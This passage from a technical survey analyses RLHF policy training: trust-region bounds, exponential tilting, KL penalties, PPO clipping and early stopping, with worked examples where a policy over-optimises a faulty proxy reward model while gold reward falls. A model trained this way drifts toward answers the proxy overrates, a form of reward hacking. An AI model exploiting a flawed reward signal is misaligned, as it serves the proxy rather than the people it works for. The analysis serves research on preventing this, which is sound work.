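This estimate uses the states that the old policy visits. The new policy visits somewhat different ones, where π′ may do worse. The proof bounds the resulting error as follows. At time t, the probability that the agent has not yet taken any action from π′ is (1 − α)^t, and in that case its distribution over states is the same as before. Otherwise the average advantage of π′ may differ from the estimate by up to 2ε, where ε is the largest average advantage of π′ in any state, ignoring sign. Adding up the discounted errors gives

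change in expected reward ≥ α/(1 − γ) × [𝔸 − 2αγε / (1 − γ(1 − α))].

For small α, the gain grows with α and the penalty with α². The table shows the bound for γ = 0.9, 𝔸 = 0.1 and ε = 0.2.

| α | First-order gain | Largest penalty | Guaranteed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.003 | +0.007 |
| 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.012 | +0.008 |
| 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.062 | −0.012 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.189 | −0.089 |

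Every α below about 0.037 guarantees an improvement. For larger α, the reward may still rise, but the theorem no longer rules out a fall. Kakade and Langford add that the bound can be exact in a two-state example, so a better proof could not remove the penalty in general.

Mixtures are awkward to work with when the policy is a neural network. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the result to any new policy, however the algorithm produces it. They measure the size of the change by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the action probabilities. If α is now the largest such distance in any state, and ε the largest advantage of any action in any state, again ignoring sign, then

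expected reward of new policy ≥ first-order estimate − 4εγα²/(1 − γ)².

The squared distance is at most the KL divergence, so the bound still holds with a penalty on the KL divergence instead. An algorithm that maximises the right-hand side at every update never reduces the expected reward if the advantages are exact. But the penalty allows only tiny steps. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, its coefficient is 39,600, so an update that moved the policy by 0.001 nats in some state would need an estimated gain of more than 39.6 to guarantee an improvement. Schulman and colleagues therefore replaced the penalty with a fixed limit on the average KL divergence per update, an ancestor of PPO's per-step limit.

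The penalty in these policy bounds has the same form as the h²M/2 in boosting, but it comes from the effect of early actions on later states rather than from the curvature of the loss. It vanishes when γ is 0, because only the immediate reward then matters.

Total step size also matters in policy optimisation. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* concerns one update at a time, but *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2013) gives a guarantee for conservative policy iteration once the sum of its mixing weights α passes a threshold. *Neural Proximal/Trust Region Policy Optimization Attains Globally Optimal Policy* (2019) bounds the shortfall of the best policy found so far by a fraction whose numerator includes a constant times the sum of h² and whose denominator includes the sum of h, where h is the step size at each update. Apart from errors in fitting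 the neural networks, the shortfall therefore vanishes under much the same conditions as in boosting.

### Conservative policy iteration as boosting

Scherrer and Geist (2014), in *Local Policy Search in a Convex Space and Conservative Policy Iteration*, showed that the connection with boosting is exact. They applied a known boosting algorithm, AnyBoost.L1, to policies. Each round has two steps:

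1. Compute the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the policy, and find the simple policy that best matches it.
2. Mix that policy into the current one with weight α, the learning rate.

The best match is the simple policy with the largest average advantage over the states that the current policy visits. This is also the candidate π′ in conservative policy iteration, so conservative policy iteration is a special case of boosting with a particular choice of learning rates. *On Connections between Constrained Optimization and Reinforcement Learning* (Vieillard, Pietquin and Geist, 2019) links conservative policy iteration to the Frank-Wolfe method, a standard way of optimising over a set of mixtures by moving part of the way towards one member at a time.

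This supports the analogy more directly than the boosted-tree version of PPO in the first section, because the learning rate has a derivation as well as a name. One difference is that Friedman's update adds a new tree without changing the old ones, so the predictor's total weight can keep growing. Mixing in a new policy scales down all the earlier ones, so the weights always sum to one. With α = 0.1, the original policy's share after 20 rounds is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The sum of the α's can still grow without limit, and as it does, the original policy's share goes to zero.

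Scherrer and Geist also prove that if the set of available policies contains all its own mixtures, there is a bound on how far any local optimum can be from the best policy overall. They call this condition strong. The usual parameterised policies, including language models, do not satisfy it, because averaging the probabilities from two parameter settings generally gives a policy that no single setting can produce.

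This derivation does not address overfitting. Conservative policy iteration uses a small learning rate so that the expected reward improves at every update, and Scherrer and Geist suggest that searching for the best step size might speed it up. Their version of boosting keeps the learning rate from supervised learning, but it has no finite sample of labels and no separate test of what the policy has learned.

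### The reward in the guarantee

All these policy theorems are about the reward the algorithm receives. In RLHF that is the proxy reward, so a guarantee of steady improvement applies only to the proxy. The gold reward may rise or fall.

For example, suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The reward model has judged A and B correctly but badly overrates C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
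| Proxy reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Gold reward | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The reference policy has an expected proxy reward of 0.41 and an expected gold reward of 0.38. Conservative policy iteration would choose "always answer C" as its candidate. Mixing it in with weight 0.1 raises the proxy reward by 0.159 and lowers the gold reward by 0.138. With weight 0.01, both changes are a tenth as large. At any step size, each point of proxy reward gained lowers the gold reward by 0.87 points. The smaller step is safer only because it moves the policy less far in the same direction, and about ten such steps do the same damage as one larger step.

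An algorithm can guarantee something about a second quantity if it can measure that quantity. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) covers problems where a policy must earn reward while keeping certain other quantities within limits. It uses samples from the current policy to approximate the reward and those quantities near that policy, and small steps keep the approximations accurate. The same method could protect the gold reward in RLHF only if training had a usable estimate of it.

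Even for the proxy reward, the guarantees are weaker in practice than in theory. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) observes that the guarantees behind mainstream algorithms apply only in tabular or nearly tabular settings, where an algorithm can adjust the policy in each state more or less separately. A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a change that helps with one prompt affects others.

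### When a whole answer is one action

The reward model scores finished answers. *Back to Basics* (2024) points out that RLHF therefore reduces to a bandit problem, one in which the agent takes a single action and receives its reward at once. The prompt is the only state, the complete answer is the action, and the text changes in a fully predictable way as the model adds tokens. The expected proxy reward for a prompt is then

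J(π) = Σ π(y)·r(y),

summed over the possible answers y. This is a weighted sum of the probabilities π(y), so it is linear in them and its second derivative is zero. A first-order estimate is exact for a change of any size. The penalties in the policy bounds vanish accordingly, because the action has no effect on later states.

Over-optimisation can still occur. Suppose each update chooses the policy that maximises the expected proxy reward minus 1/h times the KL divergence from the most recent policy. This is the objective from the first section with τ = 1/h and the most recent policy in place of the reference policy, so each update multiplies the answers' probabilities by e^(h·r) and rescales them. Together, n updates multiply each reference probability by e^(nh·r) and rescale the results, so the final policy depends only on nh, the total step size. Ten updates with h = 0.1 give the same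 policy as one update with h = 1. For the three answers above, the path is:

| Total step size | Expected proxy reward | Expected gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 1.28 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 1.56 | −0.16 |

At first the policy mainly moves from A to B, which is a real improvement, and later it moves from B to C. The gold reward peaks at a total step size of about 1.5 whatever h is, so early stopping would help here but shrinkage would not. This is a counterexample to premise (4) if that premise means that curvature makes the two rewards diverge.

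The objection to treating an answer as one action is that training usually works on tokens. *From r to Q* (2024) describes this as a contradiction in standard RLHF, which learns its reward as if for a bandit but optimises the policy token by token. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is not linear in them. Suppose the only rewarded answer, worth 1, consists of two particular tokens, each with probability 0.5. Raising both probabilities to 0.6 raises the expected reward from 0.25 to 0.36. The first-order estimate, which adds the effects of changing each probability alone, is 0.35 because it omits the extra 0.01 from changing both at once.

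Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive the corresponding bound for language models. For an answer of T tokens, the error of the first-order estimate is at most

2ξT(T − 1)D²,

where ξ is the largest possible reward, ignoring sign, and D is the largest total variation distance at any token. In the two-token example the bound is 0.04, four times the actual error. At T = 1 it is zero, in agreement with the bandit view. The curvature thus depends on whether one describes the policy by its answers or by its tokens, although the policy and its expected reward are the same under both descriptions.

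The token-level bound soon becomes useless for long answers. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) consider a case with 4,096 tokens and a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 nats at each token. The classical bound allows an error of 1,677, although the reward cannot exceed 1. Their own bounds, which also use the whole answer's divergence, reduce this to 8.2, or to 4.1 with direct measurements of total variation. Those figures are still too large to guarantee an improvement in this case, so the policy would have to move even less. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a change to an early token affects everything after it, and therefore recommends stricter limits near the start of an answer. These results concern how accurately training can predict the proxy reward.

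If the whole answer is the action, curvature can still enter through the model's parameters, the KL penalty and the reuse of samples.

Training changes a network's parameters, and the probabilities of its answers depend nonlinearly on them. In the simplest case, two answers have rewards 1 and 0, and a single number θ sets the probability of the better one to 1/(1 + e^−θ). At θ = 0 the expected reward is 0.5 and its slope is 0.25. If θ increases by 0.2, the first-order prediction is 0.550, which matches the actual expected reward to three decimal places. If θ increases by 2, the prediction is 1.0 but the actual value is only 0.88. The larger step raises the proxy reward by less than predicted, but still raises it.

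*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) analyses the general case with one parameter for each answer and rewards between 0 and 1. Mei and colleagues show that the error of the first-order approximation is at most 5/4 times the squared size of the parameter change. This bound has the same form as the h²M/2 in boosting, with M = 5/2. With exact gradients and a learning rate of 2/5, the policy approaches the highest-scoring answer, and its shortfall in expected reward shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of updates.

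Later work shows that such a small learning rate is sufficient but not necessary. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that a policy of this kind, trained on sampled answers, converges to the answer with the highest mean reward under any constant learning rate, provided no two answers tie. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the result to policies whose scores are weighted sums of features, under conditions on those features. So if the reward is a faulty proxy, lowering the learning rate does not prevent the policy from converging to the answer with the highest mean proxy reward. In the three-answer example, that answer is C, which has a gold reward of −1.

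Step size does matter for some other algorithms. *Small steps no more* notes that more aggressive update rules, including the natural policy gradient, can converge to a worse answer before sampling the others enough. Small steps may prevent this failure to find the answer with the highest proxy reward, but over-optimisation can occur when training does find that answer.

**The KL penalty.** The expected reward is linear in the answer probabilities, so all of the penalised objective's curvature comes from the KL penalty. With two answers and a penalty of τ, the objective's second derivative with respect to the probability p of the first answer is −τ/(p(1 − p)). For τ = 0.5, this is −2 at p = 0.5 and about −50 at p = 0.99. A large step can therefore overshoot the policy that maximises this objective, which in the first section's example gave answer A a probability of 88%. Small steps would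 help training settle there, but the location of that optimum depends on τ and the proxy reward. If 88% is already too high by the gold standard, small steps will bring training closer to a bad policy.

Qi and colleagues note that practical systems save time by using each batch of answers for several updates. After the first update, the answers come from a slightly outdated policy. Training can correct for this by weighting each answer by its new probability divided by its old one. In the bandit view, this gives the right expected reward on average, but the estimate becomes noisier as the policies move apart. If two answers each had a probability of 0.5, moving to 0.6 and 0.4 gives weights with a variance of 0.04. Moving to 0.9 and 0.1, four times as far, gives a variance of 0.64, sixteen times as large. The variance therefore grows with the square of the movement, much as a curvature cost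 would.

This is the closest the policy stage comes to ordinary overfitting. A batch of 100 answers has a 37% chance of missing an answer that the policy gives 1% of the time, and repeated updates on one batch will fit such accidents of sampling. A per-step limit restrains this, and the accidents change with each new batch. An error in the reward model, however, is the same in every batch, so the updates keep pushing the policy in the same wrong direction.

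## Step size and total movement in policy training

In the previous section's three-answer example, the final policy depended only on the total step size. A short derivation shows why this holds for any fixed proxy reward. It also shows when the gold reward peaks.

### The exact update

As in the bandit view, treat a whole answer as one action. Let r(y) be the proxy reward of answer y, πₜ the policy after t updates, and η the step size (h in the previous section). Each update chooses the policy π that maximises

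Σ π(y)·r(y) − (1/η)·KL(π ‖ πₜ).

To find the maximum, define

w(y) = πₜ(y)·e^(η·r(y)) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result turns the objective into

(1/η)·[ln Z − KL(π ‖ w)].

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so the best choice is π = w. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, calls this solution classical and shows that several published algorithms for training language models target it but fit it in different ways.

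In logarithms, the update is

ln πₜ₊₁(y) = ln πₜ(y) + η·r(y) − ln Z.

Each update adds η times the proxy reward to an answer's log-probability and then subtracts the same constant from every answer. After t updates from the reference policy,

πₜ(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·e^(s·r(y)), where s = ηt

and ∝ means "equal after rescaling to sum to one". This is called an exponential tilt of the reference policy, and s is the total step size.

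The natural policy gradient is a version of gradient ascent that corrects for how strongly each parameter affects the policy's probabilities. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) shows that, with one free parameter per answer, a natural-gradient step of size η is identical to the update above.

The three answers from the previous section illustrate the path, but answer C now has a gold reward of −2 instead of −1. Its proxy reward is still 2. A still has a reward of 0 on both measures, and B still has a reward of 1 on both.

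| Total step size s | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Mean proxy reward | Mean gold reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 1.28 | −0.02 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 1.56 | −0.74 | 2.31 |

Three updates of size 1 and thirty updates of size 0.1 both end at the policy in the row for s = 3. The smaller updates pass closer to the best policy on the way, but this helps only if we know when to stop training.

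### Four brakes that give the same policies

Smaller steps, early stopping, a KL penalty and shrinking the finished change all select a policy from this one family.

| Brake | Equivalent total step size |
|---|---|
| t updates of size η | ηt |
| Stopping after k of those updates | ηk |
| KL penalty τ, trained to its optimum | 1/τ |
| Multiplying the finished change in log-probability by λ | ληt |

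The third row follows from the first section, where the best policy under a KL penalty was the reference policy times e^(r/τ). The penalty also keeps training on the same path before it reaches that optimum. Suppose each update maximises the expected proxy reward minus both charges, τ times the divergence from the reference policy and 1/η times the divergence from the most recent policy. If the current policy corresponds to a total step size of s, the next one corresponds to

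(s + η) / (1 + ητ).

With η = 0.1 and τ = 0.5, this gives 0.77 after 10 updates, 1.54 after 30 and 1.98 after 100, approaching 2. The penalty therefore slows training and eventually stops it, but unpenalised training would also have reached every policy along the way. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a continuous version for a model with good and bad answers, in which the penalty pulls the log-odds of a bad answer back towards their reference value at a rate proportional to their distance from it.

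The last row of the table corresponds to Friedman's global shrinkage. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) proves that multiplying the change in log-probability by λ after training gives the same policy as training with a penalty of τ/λ. In the example, keeping a third of the change at s = 3 gives the policy at s = 1, which raises the mean gold reward from −0.02 to 0.53.

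They also tested the idea on real language models. Computing the tilt for whole answers is infeasible there, so their method mixes the scores that the reference model and the trained model give each possible next token. In their experiments, the adjusted models behaved very similarly to models retrained with a different penalty. In one example, they asked a chatbot how to make a fake credit card. With λ = 0 it gave instructions, with λ = 1 it advised against the crime, and with λ = 10 its warnings began to lose coherence.

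In Friedman's simulation, by contrast, global shrinkage barely helped, because small steps worked by improving the choice of later trees. With a fixed reward model, every exact update adds the same function r regardless of earlier updates, so smaller steps cannot improve the choice of later ones.

### How far practical updates depart from the exact one

Ordinary policy gradients do not follow the exponential tilt. *Fast Convergence of Softmax Policy Mirror Ascent* (2024) compares them with the natural-gradient rule, which raises an answer's score (the parameter that sets its probability) by η times its advantage. The ordinary rule also multiplies this step by the answer's current probability, so rare answers move slowly at first.

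In the example, the choice of update rule matters far more than the step size. One ordinary gradient step of size 1 raises B's probability to 0.506 and leaves C's at about 0.010, while an exact step of the same size raises C's to 0.043. The ordinary gradient therefore postpones the damage from C, although the convergence results in the previous section imply that it still ends at C. Replacing the single ordinary step with two of size 0.5 changes much less, giving B a probability of 0.508 instead of 0.506.

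Training token by token also departs from the exact result. Zhang notes that a token-level update generally has a different target policy from the whole-answer update. In the earlier example, the correct two-token answer earns a reward of 1, every other answer earns 0, and each correct token has a probability of 0.5. A token's advantage depends on what the policy will do next, so a correct first token becomes more valuable as the policy becomes more likely to choose the correct second token, a change that one large step misses.

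| Way of covering a total step size of 1 | Final probability of the rewarded answer |
|---|---|
| One token-level step | 0.455 |
| Two token-level steps | 0.465 |
| Ten token-level steps | 0.473 |
| Whole-answer update, any number of steps | 0.475 |

As the steps shrink, the token-level result converges to the whole-answer one. This holds in general, because along the exponential tilt each token's log-probability changes at a rate equal to its current advantage. Small steps do reduce the effect of curvature, but they do so by keeping training closer to the exponential tilt, which in the three-answer example is the path to over-optimisation.

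### When the gold reward peaks

The exact update also gives a rule for when the gold reward stops rising. Let g(y) be the gold reward of answer y and G(s) its mean under the policy at total step size s. Differentiating the logarithm of the tilted policy gives

d ln π(y)/ds = r(y) − (mean of r under π).

An answer gains probability if its proxy reward is above the current average and loses probability if it is below. Multiplying by π(y)·g(y) and summing over the answers gives

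dG/ds = Σ π(y)·g(y)·(r(y) − mean of r) = Cov(g, r),

where the covariance is taken under the current policy. It is positive if answers with above-average proxy rewards tend to have above-average gold rewards too. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a working paper, states this rule for distributions tilted by a proxy score. Putting r in place of g gives the variance of r, which is never negative, so the mean proxy reward never falls.

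In the example, the covariance is 0.20 under the reference policy, 0.07 at s = 1 and −0.27 at s = 2. It reaches zero at s = 1.27, where the mean gold reward peaks at 0.54. The condition for the peak does not involve step size.

The covariance can change sign even though the reward model stays the same, because the policy changes how often each answer appears. Under the reference policy, the correlation between proxy and gold reward is 0.72, which would suggest a good reward model. C has little effect on that figure because it makes up only 1% of answers. At s = 2, C makes up 14% of answers and the correlation is −0.48.

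*Steered Not Stirred* (2026) gives a version of the rule for the total change in gold reward rather than its rate. The total change equals the covariance, under the reference policy, between an answer's gold reward and the factor by which tilting has multiplied its probability. At s = 3, those factors are about 0.08 for A, 1.6 for B and 32 for C, and gold reward has fallen by 0.39.

Researchers can therefore study the tilted policy by reweighting answers from the reference policy, without training a policy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) does this with 8,192 sampled answers per prompt. The gain in gold reward grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Picking the highest-scoring of N answers gave the same pattern. Neither procedure has update steps, so step size cannot limit the gain.

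The gold reward may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, according to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025). The paper presents a theorem that any bounded gold reward changes direction at most once under a class of methods that includes exponential tilting.

That conclusion is too broad. Suppose the example has a fourth answer, D, with a reference probability of one in a million and proxy and gold rewards of 3. The mean gold reward still peaks near s = 1.27, falls to about −1.57 near s = 6, and then rises towards 3 as D's probability approaches 1. For exponential tilting, the conclusion holds if the gold reward itself changes direction at most once as the proxy reward increases.

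### Why a per-step limit does not limit the total

For a small increase δ in the total step size, the KL divergence between successive policies is approximately

½·δ²·Var(r),

with the variance taken under the current policy. Doubling the movement quadruples the divergence. If the variance stays roughly constant, N equal steps in the same direction therefore end at N² times the divergence of one step, not N times.

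Suppose each update moves the policy by a KL divergence of 0.001 nats. If 100 updates all point the same way, the final policy is about 100² × 0.001 = 10 nats from the reference, although the individual divergences add up to only 0.1 nats. The 10-nat figure is exact if the proxy rewards of the reference policy's answers are normally distributed, because tilting the policy toward higher proxy reward then shifts their mean without changing their variance. If the updates point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and the final policy is about 0.1 nats from the reference.

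A per-step limit can therefore control sampling noise, which tends to cancel across batches, but not a reward model's constant errors. In the three-answer example, gold reward peaks after 15 updates of 0.001 nats each. After 48 updates, the policy is 2.3 nats from the reference and the mean gold reward is −0.74, although each update was small.

Gao and colleagues observed roughly this growth in real training. Without a KL penalty, the divergence from the initial policy increased approximately with the square of the number of updates.

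Even a KL penalty doesn't limit total movement if its reference policy moves. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), on long training runs for reasoning models, reports that the penalty can dominate the objective and leave the policy almost stationary. Its remedy is to periodically replace the reference policy with a recent version of the policy in training. In the three-answer example, the optimum under a penalty of τ = 1 is s = 1, where the mean gold reward is 0.53. If the reference were reset there, the next optimum would be s = 2, and three such resets would lead to s = 4. Resets are useful when the reward is trustworthy and the aim is to keep improving, but they remove the penalty's protection against a faulty reward.

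### PPO's clipping

PPO imposes its per-step limit by clipping. Let ρ be the probability of an action under the policy being updated, divided by its probability under the policy that generated the batch. For each action, PPO maximises

min(ρ × advantage, clip(ρ) × advantage),

where clip(ρ) replaces any value below 1 − ε by 1 − ε and any value above 1 + ε by 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage and a starting probability of 0.10 contributes no further gradient once its probability reaches 0.12. A token with a negative advantage stops contributing once its probability has fallen by a fifth.

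Clipping limits how much the policy changes with each batch but not how much it changes in total, because each new batch comes from the updated policy and the limit is measured from there. The token's probability may rise to 0.144 in the second batch and 0.173 in the third, and it could reach 0.89 after twelve.

Even the bound for one batch is loose. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) point out in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* that clipping removes an action's own gradient but does not pull its probability back. Gradients from other actions can push it further out, because all actions share the same parameters. On almost all of their benchmark tasks, they saw ratios above 4 where the nominal limit was 1.2. They also proved that, with three or more actions, limiting the sampled action's ratio does not limit the KL divergence. That ratio can stay within its range while another action's probability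 falls to zero, which makes the divergence from the old policy to the new one infinite.

Clipping and a small learning rate partly duplicate each other. As *Rate or Fate?* notes, ρ approaches 1 as the step size approaches zero, so with small enough steps the clip never takes effect. Reusing a batch for many updates makes the clip take effect more often.

A remark by Gao and colleagues does not fit this picture easily. PPO's objective implicitly penalises moving away from a recent policy, which slows divergence from the initial policy. They wrote that this implicit penalty seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty, and that they did not know why. They mostly used default PPO settings and did not present the remark as the result of a controlled comparison. The remark may also concern the gap between proxy and gold reward, which an explicit penalty widened in their runs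 by raising the proxy reward at a given divergence without measurably changing the gold reward.

If the effect is real, the clip may cause it by changing the direction of training as well as its speed. An exact update multiplies C's probability by a larger factor than B's, because C has the higher proxy reward. Clipping caps both factors at the same value. Suppose each batch raises the probabilities of B and C by the full 20% and lowers A's to compensate. After four batches, B has a probability of 0.81 and C has 0.02. The policy is 0.39 nats from the reference, and its mean gold reward is 0.77. At the same divergence, the exponential tilt gives a mean gold reward of 0.51.

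This is a conjecture about Gao and colleagues' remark, and it has limits. Once A is used up, C continues to gain probability from B and reaches one half after about 22 batches, so the clip delays over-optimisation but doesn't prevent it. In language-model training, the clip also applies to each token separately, so a 50-token answer whose tokens each become 20% more likely becomes about 9,100 times more likely. The effect also requires steps large enough to reach the clip, so small steps would not produce it.

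### Experiments on step size and over-optimisation

Few published experiments vary the learning rate, the clip range or the number of updates per batch and then compare gold reward at equal KL divergence. None appears to vary only the learning rate or only the clip range. Researchers more often vary the KL penalty. For example, *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) plots a reward model's score against KL divergence for two algorithms, and varies the penalty to get a range of divergences.

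The most relevant experiment is by Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous RLHF*. They trained a 410-million-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, using a separate 6.7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. Each cycle of PPO generated N batches of answers and then made N updates, so the later updates used answers from an increasingly outdated policy. N ranged from 1 to 64, and every run made 256 updates, each using 512 answers.

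After the same number of updates, larger values of N gave a lower gold win rate (the share of summaries that the gold model preferred to human-written ones). But when Noukhovitch and colleagues plotted that win rate against divergence from the initial policy, every N followed roughly the same curve. Using older answers slowed progress along the curve without shifting it. In related runs with another algorithm, online DPO, a larger reward model did shift the curve, so the policy reached the same win rate at a lower divergence.

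The exact update predicts this result if the number of updates per batch changes only the speed of training. The experiment varied the age of the answers, not the size of each update, so it is not a direct test of shrinkage. The measure of divergence was also approximate, based on how improbable the trained model's summaries were under the initial model.

Results from code generation also suggest that more updates per batch mainly speed up training, with faster improvement under a useful reward and faster collapse under a poor one. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) compares one pass over each batch with three. Some runs used a proxy reward computed from the model's own predictions. With a reward based on the model's confidence, accuracy collapsed to 9.2% with three passes, similar to the collapse with one pass but sooner. With a reward based on the entropy (unpredictability)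 of each token, final accuracy was 8.3% after three passes and 13.9% after one. With the ordinary task reward and a suitable clip setting, three passes gave the best accuracy in the comparison, 17.8%. The accuracies were not compared at equal divergence, so they do not show whether the path itself changed.

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, provide the best evidence that lower learning rates can help. They trained models of three sizes on the same summarisation task, replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for varied answers. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, all three soon over-optimised. At 10⁻⁷, the 1-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models trained stably, and the smaller one improved on its starting point even without the bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised at both 10⁻⁷ and half that rate. With a KL penalty, the same model remained stable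 at 10⁻⁶.

A lower learning rate also moves the policy less in a given number of updates, so the reduced total movement could explain why the stable runs succeeded. Çağatan and Akgün did not compare the learning rates at equal divergence. They ran each configuration once and used GPT-4o-mini to judge the summaries, so some differences between model sizes may be due to chance.

Their measurements of successive policies are more direct evidence about per-step limits. In runs with a KL penalty, the divergence between one policy and the next stayed bounded, even when the penalty was weak enough that the policy eventually over-optimised. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model without the penalty, they narrowed the clip range to as little as 0.0001, compared with 0.2 in the example above, but the divergence between successive policies still grew and the model over-optimised.

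## Early stopping against a learned reward

Smaller steps mostly take a policy along the same path more slowly, so early stopping is the more promising half of the boosting remedy. It helps only if the gold reward rises before it falls and developers can find the peak. Gao and colleagues made the first systematic measurements of where that peak lies.

### Measuring the peak

Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges and treated its score as the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then used PPO, without a KL penalty, to optimise a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy. They scaled the gold scores so that the initial policy's answers had a mean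 of 0 and a variance of 1.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The gold reward closely followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − β ln d),

where α and β are fitted constants. A larger α means a faster early rise, and a larger β means that the gains wear off sooner. The slope of R is α − β − β ln d. Setting it to zero gives the peak:

d* = e^(α/β − 1), with a gold reward of β·d*.

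For illustration, take α = 0.6 and β = 0.25. The peak is then at d = e^1.4, or about 4.06.

| d | KL divergence (nats) | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.85 |
| 4.06 | 16.4 | 1.01 |
| 8 | 64 | 0.64 |
| 11.0 | 122 | 0 |

For any α and β, a policy at distance d has a fraction x(1 − ln x) of the peak gain, where x = d/d*. In these runs, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of updates. Stopping after half the ideal number of updates therefore keeps about 85% of the peak gain, and stopping after twice the ideal number keeps about 61%. A rough estimate of where the peak lies is good enough, and it is better to stop too early than too late.

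However, the peak's location is very sensitive to β. Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every proxy size, but β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. If β falls from 0.25 to 0.20 in the example, the peak moves from 16 to 55 nats and its height rises from 1.01 to 1.48. A stopping point that suits one reward model may therefore be far too early or too late for another. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from better answers and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

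The formula was fitted to data rather than derived. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right near that point. The alternatives that Gao and colleagues tried either extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant. They also studied best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. For this method, the gold reward followed d(α − βd), which peaks at d = α/(2β). They chose this formula using results up to n = 1,000, a divergence of about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. Reinforcement learning needed much more divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the gold reward and to reduce it, so a divergence limit for one method can't be used to set a limit for the other.

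### The KL penalty as early stopping

In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty while training the 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size. At any given divergence, the gold reward was the same whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, so they described its effect on the gold reward as "akin to early stopping". This follows from the exact update in the previous section, because changing the KL penalty and changing the stopping point give policies from the same family.

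That prediction failed for the proxy reward, although it should have held there too. At a given divergence, runs with a penalty had a higher proxy reward than runs without one. One possible reason is that some of the divergence in real training comes from changes that earn no reward, and the penalty discourages those changes. If so, the penalty brought the policy closer to the ideal path for the proxy without measurably improving the gold reward. Gao and colleagues cautioned that the result might be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), and said they had seen some evidence of this.

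### Later measurements

Direct alignment methods train the policy on people's comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. They invert the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. That policy is proportional to π_ref·e^(r/τ), so r equals τ·ln(π/π_ref) plus a constant, and the policy's probabilities imply a reward for every answer. Training adjusts the policy until these implied rewards fit the comparisons.

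Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three such methods, DPO, IPO and SLiC. They trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, with seven penalty strengths, and used GPT-4 to compare the summaries with human-written ones. As the divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. Gao's formula, with the win rate in place of the gold reward, had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d did about as well as Gao's formula, so the rise and fall is better established than its exact shape. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest over-optimised little or not at all with IPO.

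Direct alignment is supervised learning on a fixed dataset, so it resembles boosting more than other RLHF methods do. But runs with weak penalties performed best after a quarter of the data and then declined. Training had not yet used any comparison twice when the decline began, so memorising repeated examples can't explain it.

Rafailov and colleagues point instead to answers that are missing from the data. Their example has three possible answers and two comparisons between the first and second, with opposite results. The loss is lowest whenever training has changed the probabilities of these two answers by the same factor. Suppose each answer starts with a probability of one third. A policy that splits its probability evenly between the first two answers then has the lowest possible loss, but so does a policy that gives them 1% each and gives 98% to the third answer, which appears in neither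 comparison. Holding out more comparisons between the first two answers would not distinguish these policies.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* asks how the divergence budget should grow with the amount of preference data. In its theoretical model, the gold rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and any one prompt makes a fraction p of all answers relevant. With M comparisons and a budget of K nats, the gain in gold reward is at most

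σ√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

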